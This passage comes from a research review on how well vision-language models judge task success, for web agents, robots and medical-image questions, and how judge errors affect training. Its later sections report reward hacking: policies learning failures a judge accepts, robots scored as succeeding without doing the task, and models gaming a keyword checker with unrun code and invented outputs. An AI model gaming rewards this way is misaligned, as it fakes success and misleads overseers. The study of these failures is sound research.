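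Weng and Huang then made pairs of videos with identical first and last frames. The model chose between the same two descriptions for both videos, but the right choice was different for each. These are the shares of pairs for which it chose correctly both times:

| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 70% |
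| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 25% |

Guessing independently on each video would get 25% of the pairs right. The immediate answers scored lower because the models usually gave the same answer for both videos.

To find out which step went wrong, Weng and Huang replaced the video with text. When the text gave the starting state and a list of the events, immediate answers were still right for only 10% to 12.5% of the pairs. When it gave the full sequence of states, all four models got every pair right, though this only required comparing two lists. The main difficulty was therefore working out where each swap left the ball, rather than reading the frames.

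The models had trouble reading the frames in harder videos. The original event frames had printed labels and numbers. When Weng and Huang removed these and left only an arrow's position to show what had moved, scores after written reasoning fell from 100% to 85% for Qwen, from 90% to 48% for GLM, and from 70% to 40% for InternVL.

In 400 natural videos, the models first had to find the relevant event, and written reasoning did not significantly improve their performance. When the wrong option denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered Qwen's and InternVL's accuracy by about 23 points. Nearly all of Qwen's wrong answers in these cases concluded that the event had never happened. A judge of robot videos could make the opposite kind of mistake and accept a run because it missed the moment when the apple fell.

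### Robot reward models and the newest judges

Failed robot runs are scarce in many public datasets, so developers of robot reward models often have to create their own failure examples. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created them by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on these examples and on real successes and failures to rate the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

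Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes with human-verified ratings. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, and 0.89 for RoboReward's base model.

On FailBench, the same RoboReward model did worse than that base model. The measures differ, since rating a success 4 instead of 5 is a small error on the scale but could turn a pass into a fail. FailBench also includes many failures unlike those in RoboReward's training data. Weng and Huang found a similar effect in natural videos. When they chose a verifier by how well it rejected statements that an event never happened, accuracy was 8.9 points lower on statements that got a detail wrong.

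In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model partly on comparisons between two attempts, so it could learn from failed runs without anyone rating how far they got. On 100 real-robot runs covering seven tasks, Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81 for detecting failures, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. But 70 of the 100 runs were failures. If F1 treats failures as the positive class, a detector that rejected every run would score 0.82 on the pooled set, so 0.81 is weak evidence that Robometer can recognise a success.

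The most recent comparison is from October 2026. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned an open judge and compared it with newer general models. One test used 268 runs on SO-101 robots, which are low-cost arms, with labels from ArmnetBench's operators. Another used 459 runs from labs and robots that were absent from RoboJev's robot training data. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Images received | SO-101 arms | Other labs and robots |
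|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10, plus other cameras' final frames | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, its base model | Same as RoboJev | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | Full video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The general models received fewer images than RoboJev, so the table doesn't show which judge is best. But each of the first five judges did much worse on the second set. RoboJev's extra training helped only on the SO-101 arms, which were in its training data. Some of the apparent errors on the second set may be mistakes in the labels. The runs appear to come from the same collection as one of FailBench's sources, and Navasardyan and colleagues found no record of how anyone had checked that source's labels.

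RoboJev also did worse on other labs' robots when it received only the final frames. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks successes above failures, fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

Chen also had one person label 200 videos from public datasets. The labeller couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them. On the other 135, RoboJev and the leading general models were right 93% to 94% of the time. Their accuracy across all such videos is unclear, because about a third have no agreed answer to compare with.

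### The robot's success rate beside the judge's accuracy

Comparing doing and judging directly requires a robot's success rate and a judge's accuracy on the same runs, and few papers report both. Benchmark designers often select similar numbers of successes and failures, as Navasardyan and colleagues did, so the share of successes in the benchmark no longer reflects how often the robot succeeds.

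ArmnetBench makes a rough comparison possible because its operators recorded each policy's success rate and other researchers later tested judges on its runs. Guan and colleagues report both kinds of figure themselves, but only for one kind of failure:

| Robot policy | Its success rate | Judge's result |
|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, ArmnetBench's best policy | 47.6% | Balanced accuracy of 78% for Gemma 4 31B and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash |
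| All seven ArmnetBench policies | 15.0% to 47.6% | Balanced accuracy of 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Simulated tray policy before training | 66.8% | Qwen3.8-27B accepts 31.1% of hovering failures |
| The same policy during training | 97.0% | Qwen3.8-27B accepts 50.0% of hovering failures |

The judges saw only a selection of the ArmnetBench runs. If a judge with a balanced accuracy of 78% accepted half of a set made up equally of successes and failures, 78% of the accepted runs would be successes, so its verdicts would be useful for filtering.

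In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the judge missed a larger share of hovering failures as the policy improved. Training removed most of the high, obvious hovers, so the share below the rim rose from 31% to 53%. The policy had not learned to exploit the judge's errors, because training used only the simulator's verdicts. Hovering failures also became much rarer, so undetected ones fell from 5.0% of all runs to 0.9%. Part of the shift came from how Guan and colleagues updated the policy, since the judge's acceptance of hovers still rose to 41% when they applied the same update to all runs, good and bad.

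Lee and colleagues compared judges by how much a robot improved when it trained on their scores. The robot initially succeeded in 5% of attempts to move a toy monkey and 10% of attempts to open a drawer. Training with human rewards raised these rates to 75% and 90%, and training with the larger RoboReward model raised them to 50% and 80%. Training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised them to only 10% and 45%. Gemini's average rating error was 0.91 points, compared with RoboReward's 0.67. The more accurate model also led to larger improvements, but this compares two models with 20 test trials per task.

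Accuracy at a fixed cutoff can also understate how useful a reward model is for training. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% with rewards from Robometer and to 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model. But in Chen's comparison, Robometer's balanced accuracy on other labs' robots was only 59.8%. Its AUROC in that comparison was 0.82, so it often ranked successes above failures even though its cutoff separated them poorly. Robometer also scores progress throughout a run, which gives the robot more to learn from than a single judgment at the end.

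None of these comparisons used the same model to control the robot and judge the result, so they show that VLMs can often judge tasks that separate robot policies fail, but they don't measure a gap within one model. A task that is hard to do can also be hard to judge. No ArmnetBench policy could push the cable into its holder, and no judge on FailBench exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that also depend on contact.

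## When checking an answer is as hard as finding it

A judge loses most of its advantages over an agent when the task is to answer a question about a single image. The agent has no long chain of actions to get wrong and no unfamiliar menu to operate. The judge also sees the same picture the agent started with, so its evidence is no clearer. For example, if the question is how many red keys a photo shows and the proposed answer is seven, the judge has to count the keys itself to check the answer.

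Finding *x* in an equation may take many steps, but checking that *x* = 3 only takes substitution. Among text problems, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than with questions about facts or science, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Checking a count or a diagnosis is more like checking a factual answer, because the proposed answer doesn't give the judge a new way to test it.

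### Looking twice with the same eyes

Suppose a model checks an answer by solving the problem again and accepts the answer if the two match. Let *c* be the chance that it repeats an answer that was right, and *r* the chance that it repeats one that was wrong. Its true positive rate is then *c*, its false positive rate is *r*, and

Youden's index = *c* − *r*.

If the wrong answers are random slips, *r* is small and the check works well. But if the model mistook a shadow for a key, it will probably do so again, which makes *r* nearly as high as *c* and the check almost useless. A model that always gave the same answer would accept all of its own work.

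Seeing the proposed answer may also bias a judge towards it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, measured a related effect in ten open VLMs that reason in writing before they answer. They inserted one false sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, such as one about the colour of a cap in the photo, and let the model continue with the image still available. They counted only questions that the model got right without the sentence.

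On photos of everyday scenes, the models recovered from the false sentence and gave the right answer only 50% of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they were right 94% of the time. Recovery was just as poor (47.5%) on questions the models had answered with over 99% confidence, so uncertainty doesn't explain the difference. When a written description replaced the photo, recovery rose to 86%.

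The runs that adopted the false claim almost never questioned it. In the two models for which Lyu and colleagues measured attention, these runs still directed more of it to the object in question than to the rest of the image.

A judge usually finds the proposed answer in its instructions rather than in its own reasoning, and this difference can raise or lower the recovery rate. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence to the user's message, recovery rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma 4 26B. The experiment therefore shows that a stated answer can override what a model sees, but not how strongly it would affect a particular judge.

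### Voting against self-verification

A model that answers the same question several times can combine its answers by majority vote, or it can look through them and pick the best one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, compared the two methods, mainly in five VLMs trained by reinforcement learning to reason about images. They used 754 geometry questions from GeoQA170K and 1,000 questions from MathVista, which covers several kinds of visual mathematics. These are the percentages of correct answers with eight samples per question:

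| Model | GeoQA, single answer | GeoQA, model picks | GeoQA, majority vote | MathVista, model picks | MathVista, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 31.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 66.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 23.5 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

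Voting won every comparison in the table. With four samples, it won nine out of ten and lost the other by 0.3 points.

The results of Wu and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that VLMs lack the verification ability of text models. Majority voting often beats self-verification in text models too, so its advantage in VLMs doesn't rule out a generation-verification gap. Compared with a single answer, self-verification raised the scores of three of the five models on GeoQA by 4 to 6 points. The large drop in VLAA-Thinker-3B's score may be partly a failure to follow instructions, since Wu and colleagues report that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing a response.

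They also had the models pick an answer without the image. This helped in 10 of the 20 comparisons, hurt in 9 and made no difference in one, though they describe the models as verifying better without the image. Even this mixed result is a bad sign, because a model that gains nothing from the image is probably not checking its answers against it.

The "aha moment" of the title is the point where a model identifies a mistake in its reasoning and starts again. Answers with one were about as accurate as the models' answers overall. These models are all small and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may verify answers better.

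### Medical images

The strongest evidence for shared errors comes from medicine. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open VLMs, three built for medical use, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The models accepted most of their wrong answers, and they didn't accept nearly all of their right ones. The paper's results by dataset give a slightly higher average acceptance rate for wrong answers, 73%, and imply a rate of about 84% for right answers. Youden's index, the difference between the two rates, is therefore only 0.11. The models' verdicts were correct on 51.5% of the answers, whereas a judge that rejected everything would have been correct on about 59%, because 41% of the answers were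 right.

Jin and colleagues then had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own if the odds ratio were 2.3, and 93% if it were 8.5.

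Favouritism could produce the same pattern, so Jin and colleagues also compared right answers with wrong ones. The judges favoured their own answers in both cases, but on average by 7 points more when the answers were wrong. This gap varied widely between the six models. Two favoured their own answers slightly more when those answers were right, though neither difference was statistically significant.

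A model can favour its own right answers without doing so because they are its own. If it answered a question correctly, it can probably read that image correctly again when judging, whereas another model's right answers include some to questions that the judge would get wrong. Using the same perception to answer and to judge therefore predicts that a model will favour its own answers, both right and wrong.

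A more direct test was to hide the proposed answer and have the model solve the problem again. When the proposed answer was known to be wrong, the new answer repeated the error, or was compatible with it, in 79% of cases. In a count of 1,503 such cases, only 8% of the new answers were right.

Showing the models the relevant part of the image didn't clearly improve their verdicts either. When Jin and colleagues marked it on one dataset, the models accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, by nearly the same amount.

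What helped more was a narrower question. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, rechecks each answer that the model has accepted:

1. The model solves the problem again without seeing the accepted answer, which gives a rival answer.
2. It compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would distinguish them.
3. A fresh copy of the model receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it sees.
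4. The model receives that record and both answers in random order, and decides which one the record supports. If it is not the original answer, the method withdraws the acceptance.

The rival answer doesn't count as a vote. It only helps the model work out what to look for. These are averages over the six models and five datasets, with the acceptance rates for right answers worked out from the published figures:

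| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verification | 84% | 73% | 0.11 |
| Solving again, then comparing | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Self-grounded verification | 74% | 59% | 0.16 |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 0.22 |

In Andrade and colleagues' self-grounded verification, the judge writes down what to expect before it sees the attempt. This method helped much less here than on web and desktop tasks. One likely reason is that a model can describe a good shopping trip from general knowledge, but has to read a scan to describe what the scan should show.

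MirageCheck scored twice as high on the index as plain verification, but the score is still poor, and the method rejects more than a third of the right answers. Medical images are also unusually hard. In a smaller comparison, five VLMs accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

A model that checks its answer with narrow questions also has to choose the right ones. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write its own checking questions, answer them, and then decide whether to keep its original answer. With one question, its final accuracy was 51.7% on general images and 53.7% on tables. With three, accuracy fell slightly, to 50.2% and 51.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions inherit the uncertainty of the model that got the answer wrong. Final accuracy improved when a separate model did the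 judging, and larger judges generally helped more.

### Planted errors

Frontier models also miss visual errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted more than 4,000 changes in answers about images and in generated images, such as turning a dalmatian into a labrador or moving a book from under a table to on top of it. People checked that each change was a real but subtle error. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

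When a judge scored one output at a time, an error counted as missed if the score stayed the same as for the original. When it compared the original with the altered version, an error counted as missed if the judge did not choose the original. When it scored an output against a reference, a perfect score for the altered version counted as a miss. The ranges cover the four judges:

| How the judge worked | Errors missed in text answers | Errors missed in generated images |
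|---|---|---|
| Scored one output | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Scored one output on listed criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Compared two outputs | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Compared two outputs on listed criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Scored one output against a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The results for scoring a single output are worse than they look. Khan and colleagues also tested harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which shouldn't affect the score. The published rates imply that the judges changed their scores for 56% to 68% of the harmful changes to text answers, but also for 50% to 57% of the harmless ones. Many of the errors counted as detected may therefore have changed the score only because the wording changed.

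Comparing two outputs probably works better because their differences show the judge what to check. If one answer mentions a dalmatian and the other a labrador, the judge only has to work out which breed is in the picture. MirageCheck creates a similar contrast by producing a rival answer. But a judge rarely has a correct answer to compare against. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best at most comparisons, had also written the original answers, so some of its advantage could come from favouring its own work.

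More reasoning didn't reliably help the judges. When they compared two outputs, higher reasoning settings generally made them miss more errors. Sometimes a judge identified the error in its written explanation but didn't account for it in its score.

Khan and colleagues didn't measure how often these models could answer the original questions, so the results show blind spots rather than a gap between answering and checking.

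### Is checking ever harder than solving?

Checking an answer by solving the problem again should be no easier than solving it, but no harder either. Suppose a problem has one right answer, and a judge solves it without looking at the proposed answer, then compares the two. Its verdict is right whenever its own solution is right, so its accuracy at judging can't be lower than its accuracy at solving, even if it repeats all of its own mistakes.

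*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 paper on text models, reports that they were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. On multiple-choice questions, at least, such a model would be more accurate if it answered the question itself before considering the proposed answer. Shared errors can't explain why verification was less accurate, but a bias towards the proposed answer could. The models accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

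On hard mathematics problems, by contrast, the models in *Hard2Verify* were better at judging steps than at producing them. The difficulty of the problems may partly explain the difference, because when a model solves nearly every problem, its verdicts can't be much more accurate than its solutions.

The idea that models can produce things they don't understand is older. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, first published in 2023, proposed that generative models acquire the ability to produce outputs without needing the understanding that a person would need. Let *g* be performance at generating and *u* performance at understanding on a task *t*. Their hypothesis is

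*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > *ε*,

where *ε* is a reasonably large margin. In other words, if a person and a model are equally good at generating, the person will understand clearly better.

On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing the right one from a list. Because these results compare models with people, they don't imply that a model is worse at judging than at generating. With images, West and colleagues had the image generator Midjourney produce pictures and a separate model, CLIP or OpenCLIP, match pictures to captions. The matching models did worse than people but were more accurate than Midjourney, so the usual asymmetry held for images, although different models did the two jobs.

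How often a model picks the right answer can depend heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In a similar test with images, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69%. People did about equally well with both kinds of alternatives.

### The clock that wasn't there

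Checking can also catch visual errors that the same model has just made. In an example from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 described a photo in detail and mentioned a wall clock that wasn't there. When asked "Is there a clock in the image?", it answered "No".

*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts two standard ways to measure such inventions. CHAIR counts the invented objects in a model's free-form descriptions, while POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, half of them about absent objects.

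Chen and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photos from the COCO dataset. For every invented object, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and deleted it from the description if the model answered "No". The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

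This is an improvement without any help from a stronger model, but the test is incomplete. Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew were invented, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored perfectly. A working filter would also have to ask about the real objects, and would delete some of them. LLaVA's F1 of 86% on POPE, which it couldn't have reached by always answering "No", suggests that it wouldn't delete too many.

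The published shares also imply that the model, when asked directly, rejected only 35% to 39% of its inventions and confirmed more than 60%. Jin and colleagues' medical models accepted a slightly higher share of their wrong answers, 71%. The models probably differ more on right answers. The medical models rejected about one in six of theirs, so they accepted right answers not much more often than wrong ones, and their verdicts were almost uninformative.

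The original error arises because each word in a long description depends on the words before it as well as on the image. After "a cosy living room with a fireplace", a clock on the wall is a likely next detail, whether or not the image shows one. Chen and colleagues argue that a narrow question about one specific object reduces the influence of these language patterns.

An experiment in *NoLan* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined LLaVA's image encoder, which turns the image into numbers, separately from the part that writes the text. The encoder could detect whether an object was present even in cases where the full model's text got it wrong.

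A detailed description also gives the model many chances to go wrong, as an agent's run does, whereas the check concerns one object at a time. Only one mentioned object in seven was invented, but half of the descriptions contained at least one invented object.

### When a second look helps

These results fit the rule that a model's check is useful when the proposed answer turns the original question into a narrower one that the model can answer from the evidence it has. If checking requires answering the original question again, the model will mostly repeat its errors. The check also won't help if the question is narrower but the model can't make out the relevant detail.

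The clock example meets both conditions. The original task was to describe everything in the photo, and mentioning a clock reduced it to checking whether one object was there. LLaVA can often answer that kind of question, as its POPE score shows. The rule therefore predicts that the check will catch some invented objects without deleting most of the real ones. Chen and colleagues found that it does catch some invented objects, but they didn't test whether it keeps most of the real ones.

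One of Jin and colleagues' experiments is a good test of the case where a proposed answer doesn't narrow the question. They took 40 medical images, each with a box around one region, and asked whether the centre of the box was in the left or right half of the image, or in the upper or lower half. Five VLMs then judged a proposed answer, which was right half the time. Checking "left" still means choosing between two possibilities, just as answering the original question does. As the rule predicts, the models did little better than guessing, with 55% of their clear verdicts correct.

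Jin and colleagues then gave the models one of the box's true coordinates. When that coordinate was irrelevant to the question, such as the vertical coordinate for a left-or-right judgment, 53% of the verdicts were correct. When it was relevant, the models only had to judge whether it was above or below the midpoint, but accuracy rose to just 60%.

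## Using verdicts to steer, train and score agents

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used, so a judge can be good enough for one job and harmful in another. If a judge wrongly rejects a web agent's finished work, the agent may only lose time rechecking it. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed run during training, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Sending work back

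Suppose a critic checks an agent's work whenever the agent tries to stop, and tells it to continue if the work looks flawed. Let *s* be the agent's success rate without the critic. After a rejection, let *f* be the chance that the agent fixes work that had failed, and *b* the chance that it spoils work that had succeeded. With the critic, the success rate becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) · TNR · *f* − *s* · (1 − TPR) · *b*.

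In Andrade and colleagues' experiment on VisualWebArena, false alarms did little harm. Their better critic used self-grounded verification, which means it described a good run before seeing the attempt. It wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still went on to succeed at nearly all of these, so false alarms led to failure on only 0.8% of all tasks. Correct rejections turned 10% of tasks from failures into successes. The net gain of about 9 points accounts for the rise in the agent's success rate from 45% to 54%.

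The plain critic's low true negative rate only partly explains why it raised success to just 46%. It accepted flawed work on 30% of tasks. The agent alone failed on 55%, so the critic must have caught flawed work on roughly 25%, yet the agent went on to complete hardly any of those tasks. Perhaps a plain critic mostly catches obvious failures, where the agent is stuck and can't do better when told to. The self-grounded critic also catches omissions that are easy to fix, such as not comparing prices, and its feedback may be more specific.

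On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the plain critic raised success from 22% to 24% and the self-grounded one raised it to 27%. The results were stranger for a simulated robot arm that had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it:

| Critic | Completed at least one subtask | Completed both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Plain | 78% | 16% |
| Self-grounded | 72% | 32% |

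Andrade and colleagues attribute the plain critic's result to agreement bias, because the critic rarely made the robot replan. But a critic that accepted everything would have left the robot at 24%, so leniency alone can't explain the fall to 16%. Either some of the critic's interventions did harm or the fall is partly chance. All the percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 attempts per row. If that was the sample size, the eight-point fall is a difference of only four attempts.

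Even perfect verdicts have a limited effect. Andrade and colleagues also let the web agent retry tasks over three rounds. After each attempt, a verifier judged the run and the agent wrote notes for its next try. Success rose by up to 21 points when the verdicts came from the benchmark's own scripts, by up to 10.4 points with self-grounded verification, and barely at all with the plain judge. Some of the 21 points probably come from extra chances to succeed by luck, which the scripts would detect, rather than from the notes. People complete 89% of these tasks, so an agent that always knows when it has failed still lacks some of the skills it needs.

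### Choosing among several plans

A critic can also judge possible plans before the agent acts, if something can predict their outcomes. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to robot models that write a short plan in words before they generate movements. On familiar tasks, the plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might plan to pick up a can of soup but grasp the cream cheese.

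Their method samples several sequences of movements for the same written plan and runs each one in a simulator. A VLM then picks the sequence whose result best matches the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. The advantage grew when the robot model had more training data, because the VLM had better candidates to choose from. The robot was simulated, so copies of the simulator could predict the result of each sequence. A physical robot would need a model of the world accurate enough to replace the simulator.

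False positives are the more serious error in this kind of selection. Suppose each candidate works with probability *p*, and the robot picks at random among those that the judge accepts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chosen candidate works with probability

*p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR),

which is the judge's precision. More candidates make it likelier that the judge accepts at least one, but they can't raise success above this figure. With *p* at 30%, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the limit is 56%. Eliminating the false negatives would raise it only to 59%, whereas halving the false positives would raise it to 72%.

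*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) tested plan selection on a physical robot arm that moved coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposed three plans, a learned model predicted the result of each, and a critic trained for the purpose scored the predictions. The robot completed 50 of 60 tasks (83.3%), compared with 32 of 60 (53.3%) when it carried out GPT-4o's first plan.

Better plans explain only a small part of that difference. GPT-4o's first plan was correct 93.3% of the time, and verification raised this to 100%. The remaining gap of more than 20 points comes from grasps and placements that slipped, although both systems used the same low-level skills. The critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, but with so few trials, the gap could also be partly due to luck. In a simulated test of five subtasks in a row, the full system completed 75% of sequences and GPT-4o alone completed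 70%, which Eze and Crick treat only as supporting evidence.

They also describe a critic whose verdicts were uninformative. When they replaced their predictive model with an earlier one, plans the critic accepted succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans it never accepted but the robot carried out anyway.

### Verdicts as rewards

In training, a judge's verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability *p*. It receives a reward for a success with probability TPR and for a failure with probability FPR, so its expected reward is

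*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · *p*.

With a perfect judge, an agent's expected reward equals its success rate, *p*. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking enabled had a true positive rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 45%. With a judge that has those rates, the expected reward is 0.45 + 0.45*p*, so if the agent improves from 20% to 40% success, its average reward rises only from 0.54 to 0.63.

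The constant 0.45 cancels out in methods that compare each attempt's reward with the average. Subtracting the average reward from the expected reward leaves (TPR − FPR)(1 − *p*) for a success and −(TPR − FPR)*p* for a failure. With a perfect judge, these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*, so the judge's errors shrink both signals by the same factor, Youden's index (TPR − FPR), without changing their direction. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this is exact if the method only subtracts the average. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor.

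A weak signal is a bigger problem when tasks are hard. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of training, the share of wrong answers *w* changes at the rate

−*η* · (*J* / *σ*) · *w*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *η* is the learning rate, *J* is Youden's index and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Even with a perfect judge, a model that fails 95% of the time learns 12 times more slowly than one that fails half the time.

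Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the theory. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a code model while flipping some of its rewards at random. The model's best test score was 0.892 with 5% of wrong programs accepted and 5% of correct ones rejected. It was 0.896 with half of the correct programs rejected, 0.878 with half of the wrong ones accepted, and 0.851 with both error rates at 40%. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

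Training sometimes goes worse than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at an index of 0.4. It also reports experiments by Rad and colleagues in which a code model scored 20.8 without errors. At an index of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

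### Failures that look like successes

The derivation assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on how the agent fails. In reality, some failures fool a judge much more often than others, and an agent in training can learn to produce those. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of attempt | Share at the start | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 90% |
| Failure that looks like a success | 5% | 95% |
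| Obvious failure | 85% | 5% |

At the start, this judge accepts 10% of all failures and has an excellent Youden's index of 0.80. But an agent that always produced convincing failures would earn an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one that always succeeded. Training that maximised the reward would therefore produce an agent that never did the task, and the same judge, unchanged, would then accept 95% of failures.

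Convincing failures can undermine training even if they receive no more reward than successes. If the judge accepted 90% of both and the failures were easier to produce, the agent would get no more reward for learning the real task.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and fit it in place, using only yes-or-no verdicts from a VLM. The VLM often judged an attempt successful before the robot had finished, for instance while the arm was still lifting the nut. Over five training runs, the average reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

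They then kept the same VLM and changed only its instructions. A second VLM repeatedly rewrote the task description, and the method kept each new version that scored higher at judging a few human or scripted demonstrations. The score was the true negative rate plus 0.01 times the true positive rate, so avoiding false positives mattered far more than recognising successes. On a task where the robot had to move a can, the false positive rate on clips from the demonstrations fell from 26.1% to 0%, and the true positive rate fell from 100% to 68.8%.

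Youden's index therefore fell from 0.74 to 0.69, which in the simple theory means slightly slower learning, but the robot learned the task much better with the new instructions. The index was misleading because it weights the two errors equally, although the robot could exploit only one of them. Gumbsch and colleagues also calculated it from clips of successful demonstrations that they had cut short, rather than from the failures a robot discovers while learning.

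The method also worked on a physical robot, which learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-defined success check. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions. Such a lopsided scoring rule is risky because it nearly rewards instructions that reject everything. Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result, partly to avoid this.

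Much larger models have the same weakness. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, nearly all simulated, with a VLM's estimates of progress as the only reward. The robot succeeded at least 50% of the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini. In many of the failures, the robot had learned movements that these judges scored highly but achieved almost nothing. The judges might treat a gripper close to an object as holding it, or an object hidden from the camera as lifted.

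SOLE-R1, a judge with 8 billion parameters that Schroeder and colleagues trained to reason about robot videos, reached the same level on 24 tasks. When they reviewed 100 runs by hand, reporting success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events such as a latch releasing, so the robot got no reward for real progress. Such false negatives can hinder training, especially when a robot starts with random movements and may rarely succeed.

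Whether an agent learns to exploit a checker's error also depends on how easily the agent can find it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker and trained small language models on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched to another format and reached nearly the same final score. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was passing nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50, and learning stalled.

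In *Checking the Checkers*, one type of checker accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to an ordinary solution, but they stopped improving too early and finished at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. When the word was "python", they wrote code that nobody ran, followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The false positive rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Either word was enough to pass the checker, but "python" also came with a bad way of solving the problem.

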